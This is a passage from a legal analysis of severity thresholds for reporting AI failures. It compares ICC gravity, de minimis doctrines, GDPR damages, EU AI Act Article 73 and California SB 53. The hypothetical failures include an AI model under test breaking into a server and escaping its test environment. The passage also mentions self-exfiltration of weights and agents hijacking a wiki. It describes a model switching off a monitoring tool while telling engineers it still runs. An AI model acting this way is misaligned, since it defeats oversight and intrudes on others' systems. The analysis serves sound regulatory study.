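The Office has not always kept the minimum gravity requirement separate from its choice of which cases to prioritise. In 2006 the then Prosecutor, Luis Moreno-Ocampo, declined to investigate the abuse of Iraqi civilians by British soldiers, partly on grounds of gravity. *(In-)Sufficient Gravity of Cases before the International Criminal Court*, a 2022 article by the law professor Ingrid Mitgutsch for Völkerrechtsblog, explains that he compared the small number of cases with three other situations, which involved thousands of killings. Article 17 does not require a case to be worse than others,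 though such a comparison would be a sensible way to set priorities. By 2020, after receiving new evidence and with more case law to follow, the Office had concluded that the British cases were grave enough. It still did not proceed, because it could not show that the British authorities were unwilling or unable to deal with the crimes themselves.

Bensouda's refusal to investigate in the Comoros case looks like a similar mistake. Ten killings and some fifty injuries are hard to call marginal, even if the Court had more urgent work. She might have had better reasons to give the case low priority than to call it inadmissible, although a Prosecutor has less freedom to openly set aside a case that a member state has referred.

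### Are the factors too open?

A list of factors without weights can support almost any result. The legal scholar Margaret deGuzman argues that the vagueness of "gravity" threatens the Court's legitimacy, and the Court's record partly supports her. In 2010 the judges admitted a case involving twelve deaths, and in 2014 the Prosecutor rejected one involving ten. On the Mavi Marmara, the Prosecutor and the judges considered the same facts under the same headings and disagreed about nearly all of them. Mitgutsch is more optimistic and describes the Al Hassan criteria as detailed and well balanced. They are more detailed than any earlier criteria, but the judges did not explain what to do when the factors conflict.

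The usual objection to a fixed minimum number of deaths is that it would exclude cases that matter, as the Court's own cases show. A minimum of eleven would reproduce the results for Haskanita and the Mavi Marmara, but it would exclude Al Hassan, whose charges included no killings. It would also exclude Ahmad al-Mahdi, whom the Court sentenced to nine years in 2016 for destroying religious and historic buildings in Timbuktu. Even a minimum of one death would exclude both cases.

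Counting victims instead of deaths is also a problem, because the total depends on who qualifies as a victim. In Al Hassan's case, it could be a few dozen, 882 or the population of a city. A numerical rule would be predictable only if the law also defined the term. Financial regulators use fixed numbers, but lost money and affected customers are easier to count than victims of persecution.

The reply succeeds against a rule that uses numbers alone, but a law could also treat every case above a certain number as grave enough and use the factors to judge the rest. Large cases would then be predictable, and small but important ones could still qualify.

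The vagueness also matters less when the minimum is low. If judges turn away only marginal cases, lawyers can predict that most challenges will fail without knowing how the factors will combine. The same vague list causes much more trouble when the Prosecutor has to use it to choose a few cases out of many.

### The factors applied to failures A to D

Like Article 8 bis, the factors can apply to the four AI failures only if a legislator adopts them in a different law. In December 2025 the Prosecutor's office issued a policy on cyber-enabled crimes that, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), applies the Rome Statute fully to conduct in cyberspace. But a computer break-in or a biased hiring tool would still have to meet the definition of one of the Court's four crimes.

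Failure C, the five-hour payment outage, is the clearest candidate for exclusion. It affected 60,000 customers, far more than the number of direct victims in Al Hassan's case, but each lost 2 euros and got it back. The rule that numbers alone do not decide gravity usually helps to admit cases with few victims, but here it excludes one with many.

Failure A, in which a triage system's error leads to one patient's death, would probably pass a minimum that excludes only marginal cases. A prosecutor choosing between cases might still decline it, since the error was honest and the developer may have played only a small part. Failure B, in which a hiring tool wrongly rejected 40,000 applicants from one ethnic group, would be a stronger candidate at both stages because its scale is large and its effect discriminatory. A discriminatory motive would be harder to prove, as the company may not have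 known what its tool was doing.

The result for failure D, the break-in by a model under test, depends on who else relied on the server. If the company provided security for hospitals and had to suspend its service while it checked for damage, judges who followed the Abu Garda decision would count the effect on those hospitals. If nobody else suffered, they might well find the break-in marginal.

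That would be a poor result for a reporting law. Like the manifest-violation test, the ICC's factors cover only what has already happened, so a reporting law that borrowed them would need to add the harm that could have followed. It should also leave out manner and role. A company can often roughly describe the nature, scale and impact of a failure within days, but it may need months to establish how the failure came about and who was responsible. Those two factors fit better in a sanction trigger, which an authority applies after investigating.

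The ICC's gravity requirement can be low enough to exclude only marginal cases because the definitions of its crimes already exclude most minor wrongs. The OECD's definition of an AI incident sets no minimum amount of harm, so it excludes very little. If a legislator combined that definition with the ICC's minimum, companies would have to report every failure that was even slightly more than trivial.

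## De minimis rules: when the law ignores small breaches

The International Criminal Court turns away cases of marginal gravity, and national courts have long done much the same under the maxim *de minimis non curat lex* ("the law does not concern itself with ..."). A glossary entry by ICLR, a publisher of English law reports, describes the maxim as a threshold. A de minimis rule applies the maxim by setting a floor, a severity threshold so low that only the smallest breaches fall below it.

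A minimum threshold saves court time, since a judge who spends a morning on a dispute over one euro cannot spend it on another case. It also helps keep punishment proportionate. A criminal record can lead to someone losing a job, which is a severe consequence for stealing chewing gum. A third reason is that legislators write offences in general words that cover conduct they never had in mind. Read literally, a law against impersonating a police officer might cover a Halloween costume. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report #34* (2018), a proposal for the American capital, argues that drafters can rarely exclude such conduct without also excluding conduct that deserves punishment.

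The philosopher Jeremy Bentham attacked the de minimis maxim in *Of the Influence of Time and Place in Matters of Legislation*. English judges used it to refuse certain claims of ten pounds or less. Ten pounds, he wrote, could keep a family for half a year, so a loss that looks trifling to a judge may be serious for the person who bears it.

### Dismissing a charge that fits the offence

The Model Penal Code is a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, published in 1962. Section 2.12 requires a judge to dismiss a prosecution if the conduct did not cause or threaten the harm the offence is meant to prevent, or if that harm was too slight to justify a criminal conviction. The judge must also dismiss if the conduct was customarily tolerated, such as a neighbour's usual shortcut across a garden, or if the legislature cannot reasonably have had such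 conduct in mind when it created the offence.

Hawaii, Maine, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the territory of Guam have adopted versions of the section. Judges there have dismissed charges over three pieces of bubble gum worth 15 cents and over shelter given to a runaway teenager. Without such a statute, a court may be unable to dismiss a trivial charge. In Washington, D.C., an animal rights activist shoved a security guard, moving his hands only five or six inches. The appeal court upheld his assault conviction because the city's legislature had never adopted a de minimis defence.

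Section 2.12 mentions only harm, but judges often also consider the defendant's state of mind. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission wanted to make this explicit and compared two people who each steal an apple. One is a distraught parent with a hungry child, and the other wants to make the shopkeeper feel unwelcome in the neighbourhood. The loss is the same, but only the second theft seems to deserve a conviction.

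Some kinds of offence can be too serious to dismiss even when the harm is small. A New Jersey judge refused to dismiss a charge against a prisoner who had 0.65 grams of cocaine, because possessing any amount was serious, particularly in a prison. The judge in *State v. Zarrilli*, published by Justia, discussed that ruling when dismissing a charge against an underage boy who took one sip of beer at a church function. Hawaii's courts have also held that drug trafficking is not de minimis, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-236*.

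### A real violation that an international court will not hear

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Since June 2010, Article 35(3)(b) has let its judges reject a complaint if the applicant suffered no "significant disadvantage", even if the violation was real.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Practical guide on admissibility criteria* (2026) lists cases that failed on this ground, nearly all over sums of about 500 euros or less. One applicant complained that the Russian authorities owed him less than one euro. But the judges also consider who lost the money. They found a fine of 135 euros insignificant partly because the woman fined was herself a judge. They found that another applicant had suffered a significant disadvantage over stolen goods worth 350 euros, because the thief took them from his home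 and the case was a matter of principle to him. This flexibility partly answers Bentham, though it makes results harder to predict.

The judges measure the effect of the violation, which may be much smaller than the sum in dispute. For example, a Portuguese football league complained that it had never received a copy of the prosecutor's opinion in a case where it risked having to pay 19 million euros. The judges rejected the complaint because they found that not receiving the opinion had not harmed the league.

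The Court protects some rights even when the disadvantage is small. It has refused to apply the rule to the right to life and has never applied it to the right to liberty, even when people said the police had held them for a few hours. It also finds it hard to imagine rejecting a complaint of torture or inhuman treatment under the rule. Freedom of assembly once seemed almost as safe from the rule, but in 2024 the Court rejected a Ukrainian protester's complaint because his penalty was slight and unlikely to deter him from protesting again.

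Even a complaint about a very small disadvantage must go ahead if "respect for human rights" requires it. This safeguard covers cases that could clarify the law or expose a problem affecting many people. A Romanian case over 17 euros went ahead because the country's courts needed a ruling on the principle. In a case from North Macedonia about a standing charge of at most 30 euros a month, the judges noted that 12,000 households were in the same position.

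A second safeguard once barred the Court from rejecting a case under this rule unless a national court had duly considered it. States removed it through Protocol 15, which took effect in August 2021. The Open Society Justice Initiative (2012) had summarised the debate. Supporters of removal saw no need for an international court to spend time on negligible cases, while a coalition of campaign groups led by Amnesty International warned of a denial of justice. The campaigners had a point, because a person with a small claim can now go without a proper hearing both at home and in Strasbourg. It was also unclear how much time the rule saved. The blog Strasbourg Observers (2013) reported that decisions rejecting trivial cases often contained longer reasoning than some full judgments.

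### When the kind of breach outweighs its size

EU competition law bans agreements between companies that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. In the Völk case of 1969, a German manufacturer had given a Belgian dealer the exclusive right to sell its washing machines in Belgium and Luxembourg. Gand (1969), advising the EU's Court of Justice in *Opinion of Mr advocate-general Gand*, put the manufacturer's share of West German production at about 0.2% in 1963, and only 200 of its machines were sold in Belgium in one year. The Court held that an agreement falls outside the ban if its effect on the market is insignificant, meaning not "appreciable".

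The European Commission has since set numerical limits for this idea in its De Minimis Notice. The 2014 version sets the limit at a joint market share of 10% for companies that compete with each other and 15% each for companies that do not, as the University of Bergen explains. The Commission will not investigate below these limits. It will also not fine a company that believed in good faith that it was below them, according to vLex's *Commission Adopts De Minimis Notice For Minor Agreements*.

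These limits do not protect every small agreement. In 2001 the French state railway, SNCF, formed a joint company with the American travel company Expedia to sell tickets and travel online. France's competition authority found in 2009 that they had illegally favoured the joint company over rival travel agencies. It fined SNCF 5 million euros and Expedia 500,000 euros, according to Mondaq's *French Supreme Court Confirms The Ability Of NCAs To Take Action Against*. Expedia argued that the authority had overestimated the joint company's market share, which might have been under 10%.

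Expedia could not rely on that argument after the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Expedia Inc. v Autorité de la concurrence and Others* (2012). The Court held that the Notice binds the Commission but not national authorities, which may treat its figures as one factor among others. It also held that an agreement whose object is to restrict competition is an appreciable restriction "by its nature and independently of any concrete effect". Two travel agents with a combined 2% of the market therefore could not defend a price-fixing agreement by pointing to their size if the agreement might affect trade between member states. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, rejected Expedia's appeal in April 2013 (*Arrêt no 423 FS-P+B*).

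The reasoning is that some agreements are harmful by nature, so an authority need not wait for proof of damage. But the Centre for Competition Policy (2013) criticised the judges for going further than necessary, since they had already answered the French court's question. The ruling also fits poorly with Völk, where the Court excused an agreement that gave the Belgian dealer absolute protection from other sellers in its territory, even though EU courts usually treat such protection as an anti-competitive object.

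The Commission wrote the *Expedia* rule into its 2014 Notice. In September of that year, the Court said in *Cartes Bancaires* that authorities should interpret "object" restrictively and apply it only to agreements that are harmful enough in themselves. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Competition Law Compliance* (2014), a law firm's briefing, called the judgment a drastic alteration of the law. A small agreement can still lose the de minimis defence because of its object, but fewer agreements now fall into that category.

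### Harm that a claimant must prove

English defamation law sets a higher threshold and allows no exceptions to it. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a statement is defamatory only if its publication "has caused or is likely to cause serious harm" to the claimant's reputation. For a business, serious harm means serious financial loss.

Bruno Lachaux, a French engineer, sued several news publishers over articles that reported his former wife's allegations of abuse. The Court of Appeal thought the words' natural tendency to damage a reputation was enough to show serious harm. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court disagreed and held that judges must consider the words' actual effect on the people who read them. Lachaux still won, because the allegations were grave, the articles had many readers and some of those readers knew him or might come to know him. A grave accusation therefore helps to prove serious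 harm but is not enough by itself, and even a deliberate lie is not defamatory if nobody is likely to believe it.

A later case kept this threshold from rising further. The businessman Arron Banks sued the journalist Carole Cadwalladr over a talk that remained online. The trial judge found no serious harm in the later period of publication, partly because the viewers were probably people whose opinion did not matter to Banks. In 2023 the Court of Appeal rejected that reasoning and found for Banks for that period.

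EU data-protection law has no such threshold. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right* (2023) describes how Austria's postal service used an algorithm to estimate which political parties people were likely to favour. One man, who had never agreed to this, was offended by the party the algorithm linked him to. According to JD Supra's *Österreichische Post*, he claimed 1,000 euros for being upset, losing confidence and feeling exposed.

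The EU's Court of Justice held that anyone claiming compensation for a breach of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, must show that the breach caused them damage, but the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. Orrick's *Groundbreaking Decision in Europe* (2023), a law firm's summary, gives the Court's reasons: the GDPR aims at a high level of protection, uses a broad concept of damage, and should apply consistently across the EU. If there were a minimum, the same distress might earn compensation in one country and nothing in another, where judges were stricter.

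The Court confirmed its position in December 2023, in a case about a German municipality that had briefly published people's names online. A month later it set a limit, in a case where a shop had mistakenly handed one customer's documents to another and recovered them within half an hour, apparently before anyone had read them. The judges said that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse is not damage. The need to prove damage is therefore a partial threshold, which excludes claims with no damage but not claims with only a little.

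Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in November 2024, in a case about a leak of Facebook users' data. It held that losing control of one's data is itself damage, and suggested that about 100 euros might be enough compensation.

The case against any floor is much stronger for compensation than for punishment or reporting. Compensation can shrink with the harm, as the German figure shows, so a court can recognise a small wrong without overreacting to it. Even the lightest conviction leaves a criminal record, and a trivial failure may take nearly as long to describe in an incident report as a serious one. Without a floor for compensation, however, a court may spend thousands of euros of public money on a claim worth 100 euros.

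### Written floors and discretion to dismiss

A legislator can include a minimum severity in the definition of a breach or let someone excuse small breaches afterwards. The competition and defamation rules use the first method, so an agreement without an appreciable effect on competition is legal. Section 2.12 uses the second, so the gum thief has still committed theft, but the judge may spare him a conviction. The human rights rule doesn't make the state's conduct lawful either, because the judges never decide whether the state broke the Convention.

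A written threshold lets people know in advance whether a breach will be ignored, if they can measure what the threshold refers to, but it also lets them plan to stay just below it. Discretion is harder to exploit, but two people who do the same thing may get different results. The Hawaii State Legislature acknowledges the complaint that dismissals will vary with "the differing inclinations of judges". Some critics wanted dismissals to require the prosecutor's consent. According to Hawaii's commentary, however, the prosecutor has already exercised discretion by bringing the charge, and prosecutors also differ from one another.

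The better reply is that unequal treatment already exists. Police officers and prosecutors let people off every day, usually without explaining why. New Jersey's drafters said they wanted to bring this discretion "to the surface" and make it more uniform. Maine law goes further by requiring judges who dismiss a case as de minimis to file written reasons, which others can then compare.

However, written reasons help only in cases that reach a judge, and they do not remove bias. A law professor quoted by the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission found that judges readily dismiss charges when they admire the defendant's motives, such as concern for children, though a defendant with less appealing motives may have done no more harm. The Commission preferred to leave the decision to juries, which it thought better at reflecting a community's sense of justice, but it conceded that juries are probably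 less consistent than judges.

Some lawyers would abolish the de minimis defence. In *Why De Minimis is a Defence*, Fehr responds to a fellow Canadian professor who thinks it is redundant because judges can interpret offences narrowly or discharge a guilty defendant without punishment. Fehr argues that de minimis is a true defence and that the other professor mistakes it for a challenge to the prosecutor's discretion. If Fehr is right, a defendant whose breach is trivial has a right to be acquitted.

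Discretion to ignore small breaches is more dangerous in reporting than in punishment. If a company decides that a failure is too small to report, the authority may never learn of it, whereas a charge that a judge dismisses has at least reached a court. The threshold for reporting therefore needs a clearer definition than the threshold for punishment.

### The five rules applied to failures A to D

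The table shows which AI failures each rule would excuse if a legislator adapted it for AI, assuming the failures would otherwise be breaches.

| Rule | A: triage error, one death | B: 40,000 applicants wrongly rejected | C: payment outage, 2 euros each, refunded | D: break-in, no lasting damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code | Not excused | Not excused | Probably excused | Probably not excused |
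| Significant disadvantage | Not excused | Probably not excused | Probably excused | Possibly excused |
| Appreciable effect | Possibly excused | Not excused | Probably excused | Depends on whether break-ins count as harmful by nature |
| Serious harm | Not excused | Not excused for applicants who lost a real chance of a job | Excused | Probably excused |
| Data-protection damages | Not excused | Not excused if an applicant proves damage | Not excused if a customer proves damage | No compensation without damage |

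Failure A shows the danger of copying a rule from another field. A market-share test measures a company's position in a whole market, and one patient is a tiny fraction of the people a triage system handles. An honest error also has no harmful object that would override that small fraction. A legislator who borrowed the test would need to add that a death always counts, much as the human rights judges do with the right to life.

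Failure B is too large and too discriminatory to fall below most minimum thresholds, but the serious-harm rule would require each applicant to prove a loss, which someone who would not have got the job anyway might be unable to do. Failure C would seem the most clearly trivial to any judge who considers customers one at a time. The human rights safeguard might apply to 60,000 people in the same position, but a single outage followed by refunds leaves no continuing problem to correct. Under the data-protection approach, a customer could still claim for five hours of real distress, for example from being unable to pay for medicine.

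The rules lead to different results for harmless intrusions such as Failure D. The human rights judges once rejected a complaint about labour inspectors who entered a garage without permission, because they found that the intrusion had minimal impact. They might consider a break-in by an AI model equally minor, unless they wanted to settle a new question of principle. Judges applying section 2.12 would probably be stricter, because an offence of unauthorised access is meant to prevent the entry itself. They would also consider the harm the model threatened to cause, so section 2.12 is the most useful of the five rules for near misses.

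## Kind of harm: the "serious incident" in the EU AI Act

De minimis rules start from a broad prohibition and excuse the smallest breaches of it. The EU's AI Act does the reverse, listing the kinds of harm that make a failure serious enough to report. Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction in an AI system counts as a "serious incident" if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these harms:

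- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- a breach of obligations in EU law that are "intended to protect fundamental rights"
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to report serious incidents to the authorities. A system is high-risk if its use could seriously affect people's safety or rights. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives exam scoring, CV sorting and robot-assisted surgery as examples. If a system is not high-risk, Article 73 imposes no duty to report, whatever harm the system does.

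Many words in the definition are undefined or vague, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes broad criticism from industry. The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance, but it published only a draft, in September 2025. Some of the draft's lists end in bracketed dots where more examples should be. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the final version had not appeared by late July 2026, and it seems not to have appeared since.

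### Health, infrastructure and property

One death is enough to make an incident serious. For harm to health, the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) adapts a list from the EU's guidance on medical devices. The adapted list includes life-threatening illness, a hospital stay, psychological illness that prevents normal daily life, and temporary impairment of a body function. Read literally, the last item could cover a sprained wrist. That is a low threshold for "serious" harm, though a minor injury can be the first sign of a dangerous defect.

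The threshold for infrastructure is much higher because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. The Commission would call a disruption serious if, for example, it threatened lives or disrupted "social and economic activities", which almost any long power cut does. But few disruptions are irreversible in the draft's sense. The draft's examples include patient records that nobody can reconstruct, a power substation that would take years to replace and a lost satellite.

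If an AI system wrongly cuts off a city's electricity for three days, the disruption looks reversible once the supply returns. The provider then has to report it only if it also led to a death or another listed harm. The Commission partly closes this gap by asking providers for an initial report while it is unclear whether a disruption is irreversible.

Article 73(9) narrows the infrastructure category further. Some providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only rights infringements under the AI Act. The Commission applies this rule to AI used in managing roads and supplying water, gas, heating and electricity, so the infrastructure category would hardly apply to the systems most likely to disrupt infrastructure. Its reason is that two other EU laws already require operators in these sectors to report disruptions.

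Those other laws cover some near misses, since they also apply to events that could have caused a severe disruption. But the Commission's reading seems to go further than the Act. Article 73(9) relieves *providers* that have an equivalent duty, and a software company that sells a system to an electricity operator may have no such duty.

For property, the draft treats damage as serious if the owner can no longer use the thing for its intended purpose. The amount of damage is not decisive but should exceed 5% of the purchase price. This minimum works badly for very expensive and very cheap property. Damage of 8 million euros to an aircraft that cost 200 million is only 4%, so it falls short, while a ruined 30-euro kettle qualifies. A footnote adds that seriousness should generally reflect the harm's scale, scope and monetary value, which would probably exclude the kettle but still leave out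 the aircraft damage.

The Commission also mentions a property's cultural value, its importance to people's livelihoods and whether it can be restored. For environmental harm, it relies on existing EU laws, whose criteria include how far the damage extends, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible.

### Rights: the missing word "serious"

The word "serious" qualifies harm to health, infrastructure, property and the environment, but not the infringement of rights. Read literally, the definition would cover even the smallest breach of any EU law that protects a fundamental right. Protection of personal data is one of these rights, so a high-risk system could cause a "serious incident" by sending one person's file to the wrong address.

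The European Commission rejects this reading. Under its draft, providers should report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights). Examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, and a credit-scoring system that excludes people whose names come from a certain region.

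The Commission gives two reasons why the infringement must be serious. The first is that Article 73 applies only to serious incidents, which is close to circular because "serious incident" is the term the Act is defining. A court might also think the legislators left out the word "serious" on purpose, since they used it everywhere else and the OECD's similar definition refers to a "serious violation of human rights". The second reason is better. Without a filter, authorities would receive many reports that required no action.

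A filter is sensible, but this one excludes too much. Suppose a facial recognition system misidentifies one man and he spends a month in jail. The interference with his liberty is grave, but it isn't on a large scale, so the filter would exclude it. Yet one death is enough under the Act, and the European Court of Human Rights has never dismissed a loss of liberty as insignificant. The final guidance could solve this by requiring either significant interference or a large scale. The guidance will not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has the last word on what the Act means.

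### What "directly or indirectly" covers

AI systems often cause harm through people who trust them. The Commission's draft therefore uses a broad test: a failure counts as causing a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. In one example, a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis because a system misread a medical image, and the patient is harmed. The system's error still counts as a cause of the harm, even though the doctor made the diagnosis.

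An ordinary failure can be a serious incident. The Act never defines "incident", but the Commission counts misclassifications, drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. The severity threshold depends almost entirely on the consequences, so a routine misclassification is a serious incident if a patient dies as a result. A malfunction that hurts nobody falls below the threshold, even if it was dangerous.

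The draft excludes harm that results from a user's unexpected mistakes. Harm counts only if the system was being used for its intended purpose, or misused in a way the provider could reasonably foresee. This protects a provider from answering for every strange use of its product, but it also gives the provider a reason to blame the user and not report. A hospital might say the software misled its staff while the provider says the staff ignored the instructions, and an authority can settle that dispute only if it learns of the incident.

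### Has the duty started?

The "Digital Omnibus" of July 2026, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act, mainly to give companies more time. It did not change the date for Article 73, which has applied since 2 August 2026, but it postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. These will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed by their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

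A provider probably cannot have a duty to report on a high-risk system before the law classifies any system as high-risk. Even after the postponed rules begin, the Act will generally apply to systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in 2026 and never redesigns it might therefore never have to report anything under Article 73. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

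Article 73 will probably be formally in force but bind almost nobody until December 2027, though the legislators' decision not to postpone it as well might suggest that they wanted reports to begin in 2026.

### The separate duty for general-purpose models

A different duty already applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most powerful models, whose failures could do harm across the EU. Since August 2025, Article 55(1)(c) has required their providers to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm act legal.

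Article 55 gives no deadline in days. It also relies on the term "serious incident", which Article 3(49) defines only for AI systems, although a model is only one component of a system. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds some of the missing detail. The Code is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use Commitment 9 of its safety chapter to show that it complies with Article 55.

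Commitment 9 sets deadlines for reporting the harms in Article 3(49) and adds a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. These breaches include cyberattacks, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights outside its developer's control. A company that has not signed the Code could argue that such a breach is not a serious incident unless it leads to one of the harms in the Act.

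| What happened | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Systemic-risk models (Commitment 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a rights infringement | 15 days | 15 days |

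Under both sets of rules, the first report can be brief. Article 73 then requires a complete report but sets no deadline for it. Under Commitment 9, the company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and must send a final report within 60 days after that. If several similar incidents happen within the reporting period, the company may cover them in one report.

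Two incidents in 2026 show that companies can be unsure whether to report. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), OpenAI filed no formal report about a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv observed that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI did file a report after AI agents hijacked a German wiki. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nothing was stolen and nobody has shown any measurable harm, so no deadline obviously applied.

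### Why infrastructure comes before death

The deadlines in Article 73 are outer limits. A provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link (*Article 73*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The kind of harm therefore affects both how long the provider has to report and how sure it must be first.

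A provider has ten days to report a death but two to report a ruined substation. This order makes more sense if the deadlines reflect urgency rather than severity, because a failure in the electricity network can spread to hospitals and homes while the authority waits for the report. The deadlines match those in the EU's regulation on medical devices, which allows 2 days for a serious threat to public health, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious incidents.

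The argument from urgency is weaker for deaths than it looks, because although nobody can reverse a death, the system that caused it may still be in use on other patients. The provider has ten days to report a death, and the authority has up to seven days to act after it receives the report, so a faulty system could run for 17 days before anyone outside the company intervenes. The reporting deadline is the same whether one person dies or three hundred.

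Scale affects the deadline only for a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms, or is "likely" to harm, the collective interests of people in several member states. The European Commission's draft would require a report only if the infringement is also a serious incident. This fits Article 73, which is about reporting serious incidents. Under this reading, the word "likely" does not create a pre-harm trigger, a duty to report a dangerous event before anyone has confirmed harm.

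### Can a developer recognise a rights infringement?

Gomez, Harré and their colleagues objected that some terms in AI incident laws refer to things no company can measure. An infringement of rights is one example. The developer of a hiring tool can count how many applicants the tool rejects, but often doesn't know their ethnicity or which of them were qualified. Even with that information, it would need to make a legal judgment. A test of fluent German may reject more applicants from one ethnic group than from another, and whether this is unlawful depends partly on whether the job requires fluent German. The developer has 15 days from becoming aware of the incident to decide whether to report it, and may be fined if it wrongly fails to do so.

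Defenders of the rights category can reply that courts and human-rights bodies have judged the seriousness of violations for decades. Under the UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should consider how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. The European Court of Human Rights counts ill-treatment as inhuman or degrading only if it reaches a minimum level of severity. Its judges consider how long the treatment lasted and its physical and mental effects, and sometimes the victim's age, sex and health.

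These criteria would be a better guide than the Commission's requirement that the harm be large-scale. Under the UN principles, the number of victims is only one factor, so the case of the man who spent a month in jail could qualify because of how serious the harm to him was.

But the criteria help only someone who already knows the facts. A court can order each side to produce documents and can take years to reach a judgment. The hiring tool's developer may have only a list of scores, and it can't use a definition of "serious" to work out which applicants belonged to which ethnic group. The reply therefore addresses the vagueness of the category but not the missing data.

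Two other parts of the AI Act help with the data. The Digital Omnibus lets providers and users of AI systems process sensitive information, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Act also requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system, such as an employer, to tell the provider about any serious incident it identifies. The Commission's draft allows 24 hours for this. However, the Omnibus postponed this duty to at least December 2027.

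A more basic weakness is that the deadline starts only when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a provider that never checks for bias may never have anything to report. Legislators could fix this by basing the duty on something a provider can measure. American regulators, for instance, treat it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Legislators could require providers to run that comparison regularly and report any result below the threshold, leaving the authority to decide whether there had been a breach of the law.

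### Failures A to D under Article 73

All four results assume that the high-risk rules already apply and that each system is new enough for the Act to cover it.

Failure A is the triage system whose error leads to a patient's death. The Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, and the Commission's draft gives a very similar example of indirect harm, in which a system wrongly rates a patient as low risk and a doctor misses the illness. The provider would have ten days to report the death. But if the software is also a medical device, as much triage software probably is, Article 73(10) requires the provider to report only rights infringements. The provider would then report the death under the medical devices regulation, and the authority that handles AI incidents might not learn of it.

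Failure B, the hiring tool that wrongly rejects 40,000 applicants from one ethnic group, best fits the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Act classifies CV-sorting software as high-risk, and the draft gives an almost identical example of a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity. The provider would have 15 days to report the failure after learning of the pattern, or two days if it also counted as a widespread infringement.

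Failure C, the five-hour payment outage, would probably not be reportable. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not ordinary payments. Even if the payment assistant were high-risk, the bank restored the service and refunded the losses, so no serious or irreversible harm remained. Banks must also report major outages under a separate EU law on the financial sector's digital resilience, so the Commission would expect only rights infringements to be reported under the AI Act.

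Failure D, the break-in by a model under test, falls outside Article 73 unless the model is part of a high-risk system. If the model has systemic risk, Article 55 might apply, but a break-in without lasting damage leads to none of the harms in Article 3(49), unless perhaps the model gained access to many people's personal data. A company that signed the Code of Practice would have five days to report the break-in if it was a serious cybersecurity breach. The Act also exempts research and testing before release, although MLex (2026) reports doubt about how the exemption applies to a model that escapes its test environment.

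## Level of harm and dangerous behaviour: the "critical safety incident" in US state law

The EU's AI Act makes a failure reportable based on the kind of harm it leads to. California's reporting law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53), is narrower. It usually requires both harm and a particular way of causing it, and for the worst category it also sets a minimum number of victims or amount of damage. It covers only frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

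Anyone who develops such a model must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Journalists and even legislative staff have described this term loosely, so the exact wording matters. In the enacted text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it means any of these:

- accessing, changing or copying a frontier model's weights without permission, if someone dies or suffers "bodily injury" as a result
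- harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control over a frontier model, if this kills or injures someone
- a frontier model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first three categories require harm. If a foreign spy agency copies a model's weights, the developer does not have to report it until someone is hurt as a result. The developer is unlikely to find out how the agency used the model, so it may never learn that it had a duty to report.

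The first and third categories can cover slight harm, because "bodily injury" need not be serious and one victim is enough. Read literally, the law covers a model that escapes control and causes a sprained wrist, but not one that escapes control and deletes a company's records, unless the damage is enormous. SB 53 does not define "loss of control".

Only the fourth category applies before harm occurs. It excludes deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior", such as one engineers set up to see whether the model would lie. Deceiving a customer does not count either. If a model switches off a monitoring tool and tells its engineers that the tool is still running, the developer must decide whether this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but the law does not specify how to measure the increase.

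### What counts as catastrophic

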